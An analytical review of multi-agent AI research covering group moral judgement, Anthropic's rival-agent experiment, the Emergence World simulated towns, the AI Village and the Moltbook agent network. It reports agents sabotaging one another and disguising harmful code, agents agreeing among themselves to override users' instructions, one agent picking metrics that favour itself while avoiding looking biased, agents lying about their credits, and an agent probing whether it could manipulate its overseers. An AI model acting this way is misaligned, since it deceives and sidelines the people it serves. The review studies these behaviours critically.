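Models also have their own moral leanings, which discussion with other agents can shift. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas. Some were personal, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, and others were impersonal, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Each model first worked alone, rating how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement.

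The groups judged harming one person to benefit many to be more acceptable than single agents did. The shift in log-odds was 0.31 across all dilemmas and 0.594 for personal ones, with no significant change for impersonal ones. A shift of 0.594 means that the odds of a rating above any given point rose by about 80%. If a single agent had a 30% chance of rating an act 5 or higher, the chance in a group would be about 44%.

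All six models shifted in this direction. Gemma 3 changed most (1.65), while GPT-4.1 changed significantly only in groups of three (0.57). Overall, pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. Solo agents did not go through six rounds of discussion, so part of the shift may come from longer reflection rather than the presence of others.

Groups of people shift in the same direction, and one study attributes this to groups paying more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation for the shift in the models, so its causes are less well established than the shift itself. In five of the six models, groups were more willing than single agents to accept direct harm as a means to a good end. It is unclear whether groups also became more impartial, because the paper reports an overall increase but lists decreases for five of the six models.

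The order in which agents speak can also affect their moral judgements. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates on everyday dilemmas with three models. When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict the least, but when they took turns it conformed the most, and its verdict depended heavily on who had spoken before it. As the models approached agreement, they increasingly appealed to the same values. Changing their system prompts did not remove these patterns. A company could therefore change the moral advice it gets from a group of agents by changing who answers first.

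Neither experiment shows that the agents had a moral code of their own, since nobody tested whether the judgements lasted or passed to newcomers. Both also used older models. Anthropic has newer evidence on group decisions, but it concerns factual judgements, not moral ones. Groups of four agents had to choose between options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were spread among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so most of the models could judge the evidence but did much worse when they had to pool it through discussion.

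### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also fail to cooperate because the people they work for want incompatible things. In Anthropic's experiment with rival program rewrites, described earlier, each of the three copies of a model had four hours and its own virtual machine, and the shared program ran on a fourth machine. The copies soon undid one another's work, and copies of every model tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

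Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended: force, if one agent locked the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed to a solution; and unsettled for the rest. Of Mythos 5's 120 runs, 98% ended in a truce, so only two or three ended any other way. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, forced and unsettled endings together outnumbered truces and passive endings.

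These figures make Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some of its runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, because they can also take forceful action faster. The three agents in a run were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to agree on terms. Agents from different companies might take longer to agree, or fail to.

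Many truces served the users fairly well. The agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. The users could then decide which language they wanted.

In several runs, however, Mythos 5 agents decided for themselves by agreeing to build the program in each language, compare performance and let the winner take over the codebase. The Rust agent expected Rust to win, and in its reasoning called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

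The contest had some merit, since the agents could not carry out all three instructions and comparing performance does less damage than sabotage. Engineers settle disputes in similar ways, but an engineer who lost would normally go back to whoever had assigned the work before abandoning it. The users had asked for particular languages, not for the fastest program. Someone might want TypeScript because their staff know how to maintain it, which a speed test would not measure.

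The losing agents kept their agreement with the other agents instead of doing what their users had asked. Vallinder and Hughes raised a related concern in 2024, when they asked how to build agents that cooperate for society's benefit but refuse to collude against people. The agents in the contest did not plot against their users, but two users lost their say in a decision that the agents could have referred to them. Anthropic's measure counts this outcome as a truce, just like the runs in which the agents stopped and asked a human.

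## Simulated towns: Emergence World and its predecessors

Anthropic's rival agents had only four hours together, and most other experiments so far put agents through short, repeated games. Some researchers instead give agents homes, jobs and neighbours in a simulated town and leave them there for days. Stanford researchers, working with Google, built the best-known early example, Smallville, in 2023. Its agents recorded what they observed, scored each memory for importance and periodically drew conclusions from the record. DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026) recounts that Smallville's 25 ChatGPT agents could plan their days and socialise much as people do. In 2024, the start-up Altera put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (2024) reports that they took up specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, including by voting on taxes,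 and passed on a religion. They did not invent the religion, though later retellings often blur this distinction. Smallville ran for one to seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours of real time, according to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which describes a much longer experiment.

### How the town worked

Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, ran its five ten-agent towns in spring 2026. Each town had more than 40 places to visit, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Four of the towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Names, roles, tools and starting conditions were the same in all five towns, and the runs were due to last about 15 days.

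Each agent's energy fell constantly, and it died if its energy reached zero. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more every few days by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. It could also ask for a gift or steal. One theft took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, which was more than three times what an agent started with.

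Agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for stealing, punching another agent and setting fire to a building. They could also propose laws at the town hall. Proposals could amend the constitution, create a new agent or remove an existing one. If 70% of agents supported a proposal, it passed and a separate AI administrator carried it out.

Emergence AI's post on the experiment, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, lists explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and resource hoarding. The published prompts only partly match this list. They call violence criminal and theft illegal, and the description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme criminal act. But neither these texts nor the five founding articles of the constitution prohibit deception or hoarding, and Akkil and colleagues classify deception as breaking no explicit rule. The crime counts cover only successful punches, thefts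 and arsons, so they don't measure how often agents deceived others or hoarded resources.

### Crimes, survivors and votes

| World | Crimes | Survivors | Proposals | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 58 | 332, of which 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 26 | 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 352 or 237 | 3 | 59 | most of any world, about 55% in favour |
| Grok | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | 10 | 55–85% in favour |
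| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | 2 | none |

All the crime totals except the figure of 237 come from Emergence AI. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* gives the proposal counts for the Grok and mixed worlds, and other press coverage gives those for Gemini and GPT-5-mini.

The mixed world's crime total is uncertain. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of its violations by agent adds up to 237 instead of 352, and they do not explain the gap. The two totals may use different counting rules, since the breakdown includes at least one act of intimidation, which is not on their list of crimes. The breakdown also lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, while their narrative of the same run puts her total at 56. The company says the Grok world went extinct in about four days, but its daily table records new violations on six dates. These discrepancies do not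 change the broad ranking of the worlds, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Some press accounts introduced new errors. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, counts all 332 votes in the Claude world as votes in favour, but about seven must have been against. Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, says the mixed world had three models, but it had four. A Romanian report, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, describes a couple in the Gemini world who burned down buildings, one of whom then chose its own removal. All ten Gemini agents survived, so this cannot have happened there. The agent was Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal, most likely in the mixed world, where Mira and Flora committed most of the crimes.

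The voting rules may partly explain the Claude world's 98% approval rate, which Emergence AI describes as a rubber stamp. The proposer counted as a vote in favour, so a proposal passed as soon as six other agents supported it, and the remaining three did not need to vote. The 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, which suggests that voting usually stopped after about six votes, and some opponents may never have had their votes recorded.

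The Claude agents were also less honest than their crime record suggests. Akkil and colleagues had another model search the logs for deception, then checked its findings against the record of credits. They confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude world, the most in any world. Typically, an agent with unspent credits told several others that it had none and would shut down unless somebody sent it one. The count overstates how often this happened, since a claim sent to five agents counts as five. All 29 suspected deceptions in the Claude world, including 11 that were part of declared experiments, came from about six episodes. Still, a headline calling Claude "the safest" reflects only acts that had a dedicated tool, which lying did not.

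### Laws that echo the prompts

The Claude agents passed about a dozen measures on their first day and had added 32 articles to the constitution by the end. They were the most active lawmakers in any of the towns, but much of what they passed can be traced to the instructions.

The agents' laws are weak evidence that the group developed values of its own, because several resemble instructions the agents started with. One of the first laws was an "Inaction Tax" that took credits from stagnant agents. Flora, the agent that proposed the tax, had a role description with instructions to push for taxes and penalties and to build an economy "where doing nothing is expensive". Another law required public research claims to be testable, but the founding constitution already required "a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration" for any discovery to be recognised. The agents also legislated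 on wagers, and an agent called Kade had instructions in its role description to gamble its resources and challenge others to bets. The agents still had to agree on these laws, and agents in other towns with the same instructions passed far fewer.

In the mixed world, an agent called Lovely, which ran on Claude, published a statistical analysis of the town's behaviour, cited earlier papers by residents and registered four predictions in advance. It also laid bricks for a monument to agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues present this as self-organised intellectual work. However, the setup encouraged it. The prompt called scientific exploration the town's "richest calling", agents gained influence by writing good blog posts, and Lovely's role was to preserve shared history and create rituals. Nobody had specified the particular form the work took, including the references to one another's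 work, so the agents contributed that themselves.

### Did the Claude agents learn crime from their neighbours?

The best-known claim from the experiment is that Claude agents, peaceful in their own town, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed one. Emergence AI calls this normative drift and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The logs contain three such acts among 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents, and one of them, Kade, committed all three in a single episode on day 10.

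By then, Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora, telling it "You burned my home twice", and then stole credits from it twice. Kade committed no other violation in 4,122 actions, and Lovely committed none.

Akkil and colleagues describe Kade's acts as retaliation, which fits the evidence better than drift. If Kade had adopted a norm from the other agents, it would probably have stolen again or stolen from someone who had not harmed it, and the norm might also have spread to Lovely. Neither Claude agent showed any sign of coming to expect theft or approve of it.

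Scarcity is not a convincing explanation either. Kade may have needed the credits (the published account does not give its balance at the time), but it took them from the one agent that had repeatedly burned Kade's home. Only 24 of the mixed town's 237 violations were thefts. Another 55 were arsons, which brought the arsonist no credits, and the remaining 158 appear to have been attacks and threats. The Claude and Gemini towns had the same scarce resources, and all ten agents survived in each, but the Claude town recorded no crimes and the Gemini town recorded 683.

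The Grok agents changed much more than the Claude agents, and in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained them, but the paper also describes the Claude pair as living among a "high-violation majority". In fact, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations.

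The Grok town's first evening suggests a simpler explanation, that chains of violence continue only when agents retaliate. The agent Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. About an hour later Flora stole from Anchor, which responded with threats. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, so fewer of these chains would have continued there, even if no agent had learned a norm of restraint. Those three agents also filled only three of the ten roles, so the comparison partly reflects their jobs.

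Akkil and colleagues base much of their case for drift on crime in the mixed town, which rose quickly and then levelled off, perhaps because the agents began to restrain themselves. But Emergence AI notes that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Those agents could no longer commit crimes, so the curve is weak evidence about the survivors' norms.

The experiment also could not show whether newcomers would pick up a town's habits, because no town gained a member. The mixed town's survivors passed a proposal to create an agent called Lux, drew up a welcome protocol and wrote Lux a letter about how its arrival would change everything. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

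Even so, Kade's retaliation supports Emergence AI's case for testing models in mixed groups. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so that town did not test how Kade would respond. A developer would want to know about the retaliation even if Kade had not absorbed a norm and had simply met more hostile neighbours.

### From the town to real deployments

Emergence AI ran each set-up several times, but did not say how many, and published one representative run per town. It found that overall behaviour was consistent across runs but the figures varied. The collapse of the Grok town is therefore more credible than the exact count of 183 crimes. Kade's thefts are the least certain result because they were a single episode in a single run. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which models are better, and the company says in its post that it is not making causal claims about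 the models. But it also writes there that safety is "not a static model property but an ecosystem property", which is effectively a causal claim.

The long running time doesn't clearly explain the crimes either. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers believe that models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but the Grok agents were fighting within hours. Time may matter more in the Gemini town, where crimes accumulated steadily until the end.

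A bigger difficulty is that the town's design invited much of the misconduct. Agents needed influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain it, just before a statement that physical violence was criminal. Blackbox's role description included "Take what you can". Anchor, supposedly a conflict mediator, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and could use physical confrontations to do so. The arson tool came with advice to use it only for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

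Akkil and colleagues answer that the forbidden tools exist to create genuine moral dilemmas. All five towns also had the same tools and role descriptions, so these cannot explain why Claude agents did not use the arson tool while Gemini agents used it repeatedly. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the four models behave differently under temptation, but it is poor evidence of how often agents would break rules at work, because few employers would give an agent a tool for arson.

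Role-play also makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. Each agent had a name, a profession and personality traits, and the tool descriptions called the agents characters. A model that burns a virtual library may be continuing a story about a vengeful character, as it would if asked for fiction. Some agents also seemed aware of the simulation. Mira, for example, posted on the town billboard to test whether it could manipulate the humans running the experiment. Akkil and colleagues do not list role-play among their limitations, and their design does not separate willingness to cause harm from willingness to play a part. The distinction would matter less if agents also played such parts when doing real work, but the simulation cannot show whether they would.

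The models were also cheaper than their developers' flagships, and Grok ran in a non-reasoning mode. Akkil and colleagues chose them to limit the cost of running ten agents for days and acknowledge that flagship models might behave differently.

Emergence AI sells agent systems, so it has an interest in what people conclude about agent safety. It argues that formally verified safety architectures must become a foundation of autonomous systems. In such a design, separate software blocks any action that does not meet strict conditions, whatever the model has decided. *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* quotes the company's researchers as warning that telling an AI not to do something is not enough and that the harmful act has to be impossible.

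The argument has some merit, since no agent could have burned a building without a working arson tool. But the experiment did not test it, because the forbidden tools were available in every town, leaving no protected town for comparison. A check on tools also would not stop an agent from lying about its credits in an ordinary message, which was the main confirmed misconduct in the Claude town. Emergence AI did release the prompts and logs, so researchers with no commercial interest in the results can repeat the analysis.

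### Texts that outlive their writers

No newcomer ever read the laws of Emergence World, so *TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to testing how a culture might build up. Its agents choose their own goals and can leave written artifacts that remain after they are gone. *TerraLingua* examines whether later agents build on these texts, and reports that norms, ways of coordinating and inequalities of power arose through repeated interaction.

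Kozobarich draws a more limited lesson from the study, that artifacts matter only when agents reuse them. A law or creed that nobody reads again has no influence on the next generation, so counting texts would overstate how much culture a population has. Labels call for similar caution, because *TerraLingua* relies on annotations from what it calls an AI Anthropologist. In Emergence World's mixed town, a model flagged 28 cases of deception, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed only 12 when they checked them against the records. Seven were false alarms, and nine could not be verified.

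The AI Village gives each agent its own computer and access to the real internet instead of placing it in a simulation. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* explains that the project began in April 2025 with four agents, based on a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for a much larger group. By December, its organisers had given 19 models 16 goals, from raising money for charity to building a following on Substack, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. The agents could deal with people as well as with one another, and their mistakes could affect strangers.

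The Village agents also lived with the consequences of their own records for much longer than the residents of Emergence World. Kozobarich describes how they leave handoff notes, lessons and even poems for later versions of themselves. According to a summary on AI Digest's timeline, the agents mistakenly believed for weeks that their fundraising had beaten a figure of $232, and they were celebrating this until a person called Adam corrected them on day 378. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. If the summary is right, regular contact among several agents did not expose the error, and someone outside the group had to point it out.

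Habits may also have passed to a newcomer. The model Kimi K2.6 joined a charity fundraiser in 2026, during the event's last days, and soon began spamming message boards for agents and then just waiting. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* jokes that it may have picked up every bad habit in the group. Copying is plausible because a new agent reads the group's chat, but Kimi might have behaved the same way alone, and nobody ran it separately to find out.

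Such comparisons are difficult in the Village because people steer the agents, and the models, audience and goals all change over time. People in the chat helped the agents raise about $2,000 in 2025, while newer and more capable agents raised less in 2026. AI Digest cautions that the project is not a laboratory experiment and can't neatly isolate the causes.

The Village can show effects on outsiders more clearly than a simulated town can. In December 2025, the programmer Rob Pike received an unsolicited email, signed "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village", thanking him for his contributions to computing. Pike had no part in the experiment and could not vote to remove the agent. He was furious, and Willison, who investigated the incident, sympathised with him. The email does not show that the agents shared a norm of sending such messages, since a single agent could have written it to pursue its assigned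 goal.

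## Moltbook: a social network for AI agents

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Unlike the simulated towns and the AI Village, whose organisers chose the agents, it let anyone send one. The site resembled Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities called submolts. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion, published manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a secret language. Screenshots spread widely, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Researchers have since tried to work out how much of this behaviour came from the agents themselves.

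### How agents joined and posted

Agents typically ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers to let a language model use their programs and files. An owner told the agent to read Moltbook's instructions. The agent then registered and received an access key, which it used to send posts and comments directly to the site's servers. The site had no page where people could post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records the site's tagline as "Humans welcome to observe".

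*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) explains that two text files shaped what an agent wrote. The owner set the agent's tone, interests and limits in SOUL.md. Moltbook supplied SKILL.md, which explained how to use the site and suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today" or a discussion about life as an agent. A timer called the heartbeat woke the agent at intervals of at least four hours. The agent then read the feed, decided whether to post or comment, and went dormant again. Its owner could also tell it to post at any time.

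An agent that posts without approval may still be following instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces an instruction file containing the line "You have FULL autonomy to act independently on Moltbook" and the advice that engaging is better than staying silent.

### The Church of Molt

Crustafarianism began on the site's second day with a post announcing that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The lobster theme suited the site because OpenClaw had previously been called Moltbot, and crustaceans moult as they grow.

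According to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, the religion treats consciousness as a kind of moulting, has Five Tenets as its sacred text and worships a lobster god called Lorb. It also promises that memory can survive in backups of SOUL.md, which is close to how these agents store their memories. The Crustafarian community had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, on a site with more than 27,000 active agents.

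The owner's role is uncertain. Li found that the founding account posted at irregular times, which suggests that a person often prompted it. Li also considers the post's absurd tone and precise numbers typical of human writing, but this is weak evidence because language models readily write mock scripture. Neither clue shows whether the owner dictated the post, asked for a religion or only asked for something entertaining. In the earlier Project Sid simulation, agents spread a religion they had not invented, and the same may have happened here.

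### Counting governance, trade and religion

Zhang and colleagues used a public archive of the site's first nine days, containing 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents. They searched all of it for keywords in ten categories. Governance had 99,952 mentions, the economy 99,379, cooperation 81,219 and religion 19,988. In the first two days, agents mostly introduced themselves. From the fifth day, about a third of the discussion concerned governance and slightly more concerned the economy. The researchers conclude that agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

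Keyword counts cannot support such a strong conclusion, because a post can mention a rule without anyone following it. The same method clearly overcounted posts about cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues' search matched 55.5% of all posts, largely because "MOLT" is both a token and part of the site's name. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead grouped post titles by meaning, and they also found market activity and community coordination among the six main themes. Agents were writing about these subjects, but neither study shows that they had working institutions, such as rules they obeyed.

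The 21-to-1 ratio of pro-human to anti-human expressions also comes from a keyword search. The search labelled 13,644 posts as pro-human and 646 as anti-human, and left about nine in ten unlabelled. The ratio is good evidence that the manifestos were unrepresentative, but weaker evidence of the agents' own goodwill, because Moltbook's instructions invited them to write about helping their humans. Li found the phrase "my human" or similar wording in 17.2% of posts before an outage in early February and in 4.4% afterwards.

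Votes are an even poorer guide to what agents favoured. A post titled "NUCLEAR WAR" had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the archive, and another agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. Zhang and colleagues report that posts trying to manipulate other agents scored six times as high as the rest. But four posts received more than half of those points, and three of them came from accounts that Li identifies as part of a bot farm.

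### Reciprocity and the "illusion of sociality"

To measure reciprocity, Zhang and colleagues drew an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first had replied to the second at least once. Between 3,083 pairs of agents, arrows ran in both directions (M), and between 142,899 pairs, they ran in only one (U). The share of arrows with a matching arrow in return is

$$r = \frac{2M}{2M + U} = \frac{6{,}166}{6{,}166 + 142{,}899} \approx 4.1\%$$

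If one counts pairs instead of arrows, only about 2% of the pairs that had any contact replied to each other.

Conversations were also shallow. Most comments (88.8%) replied to a post rather than to another comment, and no thread went more than four replies deep. Almost half of the communities became inactive within an hour of being created. The agents that wrote most about consciousness and autonomy interacted with 38% fewer partners than agents that wrote about them somewhat less. Zhang and colleagues call the sociality an illusion because the agents talked like members of a society but lacked the lasting relationships and extended conversations that hold human communities together.

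Spam probably explains part of the low figure. Four accounts wrote 28% of the comments in the archive, and a script that comments on thousands of strangers' posts creates thousands of one-way links. The heartbeat also discourages conversation, because an agent that wakes every few hours finds a feed full of new posts. Zhang and colleagues accept that the design of the agents' software may explain some of their results.

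Li found an even lower reciprocity of 1.09%, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. However, Li had only 11.6% of the comments from the period, and a partial sample will often include a comment but miss the reply. The 3.3% reported in *Form Without Function* is closer to Zhang and colleagues' result. The exact number is uncertain, but agents rarely answered one another.

### Did contact change what agents wrote?

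Agents can influence one another without replying, as they did on the German wikis. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) therefore tested whether contact changed what agents wrote. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so posts on similar subjects have similar numbers.

They first compared the average embedding of the earlier half of each agent's posts with that of the later half, for every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents changed little, and the most active changed least. The agents did not move in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

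The researchers then tested whether agents responded to votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent and checked whether its next ten posts were more like the three with the highest scores or the three with the lowest. For example, if the agent's average distance from its popular posts falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and its distance from its unpopular ones rises from 0.20 to 0.22, its "net progress" is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, which suggests that it is learning what others like. The real values centred on zero. They also barely differed from the values obtained by shuffling the scores among the ten posts, which removes any link between a post's content and its popularity.

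The last test compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on a post with the 20 it made afterward. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The researchers repeated the vote and comment tests using short word sequences, which would reveal changes in style, and again found almost no effect.

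These careful comparisons would still miss some kinds of influence. An average over 20 posts can hide one borrowed phrase or belief. The votes were also unreliable, and an agent with no record of its past scores could not learn from them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites other work in which agents shifted their content towards upvoted patterns and drifted from their assigned roles towards more general habits from training. Li, Li and Zhou's result is therefore best read as evidence that most agents changed little, and it does not rule out copying by a few.

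They also posted questions asking agents to name the site's influential users or posts. The agents did not converge on the same answers and often referred to things that did not exist. A subculture would normally have some figures or texts that most members recognise.

### Detecting people from the rhythm of posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li tried to separate human steering from autonomous posting by looking at when agents posted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person's prompts arrive at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts (σ) divided by their mean (μ):

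$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

For example, gaps of 4, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 4 hours give a value of about 0.08. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 10, 0.5 and 9 hours have the same mean but give about 1.1.

Li classified the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times in the first fortnight. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and counted as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and counted as human-influenced, and the rest were in between. Another 46,094 accounts had posted too rarely to classify.

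Li then traced six widely noticed themes back to their first posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness all started with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, with a value of 0.88. The other two themes were a supposed secret language and the "my human" wording, which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions.

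The outage in early February provided a check on the method. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach and reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall by Li's count. Li sees this as confirmation that people were closely involved in the irregular accounts.

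The method probably misses many agents that nobody was prompting, because an agent woken by its heartbeat can decide not to post. If an agent posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of its earlier choices, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time therefore scores 0.71, and the method classifies an agent as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wakings.

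The outage could also distort the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the fortnight, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.0 if that gap counted as an interval. Accounts that resumed posting after the restart would then look more irregular than they otherwise would.

Li also gives two inconsistent explanations of the restart. Li says human-influenced accounts returned first because regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage, but attributes a high share of regular accounts over the next few days to agents that didn't need to be reconnected.

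The changes in what agents wrote about are similarly hard to interpret. After the restart, anti-human content fell to about a seventh of its earlier share of posts, and Crustafarian content fell to about a third, from 0.51% to 0.18%. Li takes such declines as a sign that the themes depended on human effort. But the "my human" wording, which Li traces to the site's instructions, also fell to about a quarter of its earlier share, so a theme could fade for other reasons, including lost novelty.

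Regular timing is an imperfect sign of autonomy, because a simple script is even more regular than an agent that makes choices. Accounts that Li's method classed as autonomous posted most of one cluster of posts about claiming a token called CLAW. Li's results are fairly good evidence that many accounts did not run on a timer alone, but they cannot establish who wrote a particular post.

### Owners, bot farms and tokens

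The security breach gave more direct evidence of human involvement. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could use the exposed database to post as any agent. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that researchers traced one dramatic post to a person who had posted this way. Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, which draws on the BBC, says one researcher linked about 500,000 accounts to a single address.

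Most registered accounts never posted, and only 55,932 did so in the first fortnight. Among the active accounts, four wrote 32% of the comments that Li analysed, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts, although the comments are varied enough that several people could have done so.

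Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, identical posts or nearly identical hours of activity, in 13.7% of agents. That figure probably overstates the share of puppet accounts, because it includes agents whose only suspicious behaviour was replying to themselves. In the clearest case, the same piece of code for "minting" CLAW, or claiming new units of it, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Outside the site, a speculative token rose by 1,800% amid the excitement about conscious machines.

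Posts about cryptocurrency were less popular with other agents. They scored 34 on average, compared with 96 for other posts, and the CLAW posts averaged 1.3. Most of this activity looks like people using agents to advertise, rather than agents holding money and deciding how to spend it.

Some of the risks extended to the agents' owners. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like access keys for online services. Strangers could have used any that were genuine. The researchers also classified agents' responses to posts that tried to manipulate them, for instance by urging them to break free of their safety rules. About 5% of responses complied, 7.5% warned others or reported the post, and 17% discussed it as philosophy. Someone who wanted to turn agents against their owners would not need the agents to develop a hostile culture first.

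### A subculture, or training and prompts on display?

Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, argued early on that the site should be taken seriously. In *Into the mist*, he compared it to a "wright brothers demo" because tens of thousands of agents were meeting in messy real-world conditions. He also called it a shared scratchpad that agents might use to influence newcomers and coordinate on a large scale.

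A subculture could still form under human steering, since human sects usually have a founder too. Li traced who first posted about Crustafarianism, but not why other agents took it up. Low reciprocity does not rule out a subculture either. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) acknowledges that agents' social behaviour, if it exists, may look very different from human conversation. At a larger scale, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 active agents, found that activity and popularity were spread as unevenly as in human communities and that attention to posts faded in a similar way.

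The opposing explanation doesn't require agents to influence each other. Language models have learned from forums, sermons and science fiction. If software puts a model on a forum for AI agents and prompts it to discuss life as an agent, it will probably write about consciousness, freedom and perhaps lobster gods. Thousands of copies will write similar things, and owners who want attention will encourage the strangest posts. Li, Li and Zhou found what this explanation predicts, that agents kept writing much as before regardless of what they read or how others voted.

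Later evidence supports this. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, searched posts from April and May for strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what "we agents" are owed or threatened by. Only 26 of 227 authors made any, and two wrote 44% of them. Cha and Kim acknowledge that the prompts or training of a few busy accounts would explain this equally well. The labels are also uncertain, because a second model confirmed only 38% of the claims the first had identified.

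Training and prompts are the better explanation for most of what made Moltbook famous. Crustafarianism is the strongest candidate for a subculture because it had its own name, symbols and texts. But it had few subscribers, and there is little evidence that newcomers learned it from older members. Running the same agents with an empty feed would show whether they invent a lobster-themed religion without contact with other agents.

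### The site after Meta bought it

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026, and the team behind it joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who valued it as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". But Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that on 1 October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 7.3% were verified and linked to a person.

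Far fewer accounts now produce the posts. Li counted 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts in the first two weeks, while Cha and Kim counted 202,213 posts by 3,479 accounts in 15 days of April and May. In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, up from 6% when the site was most popular. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post every half hour.

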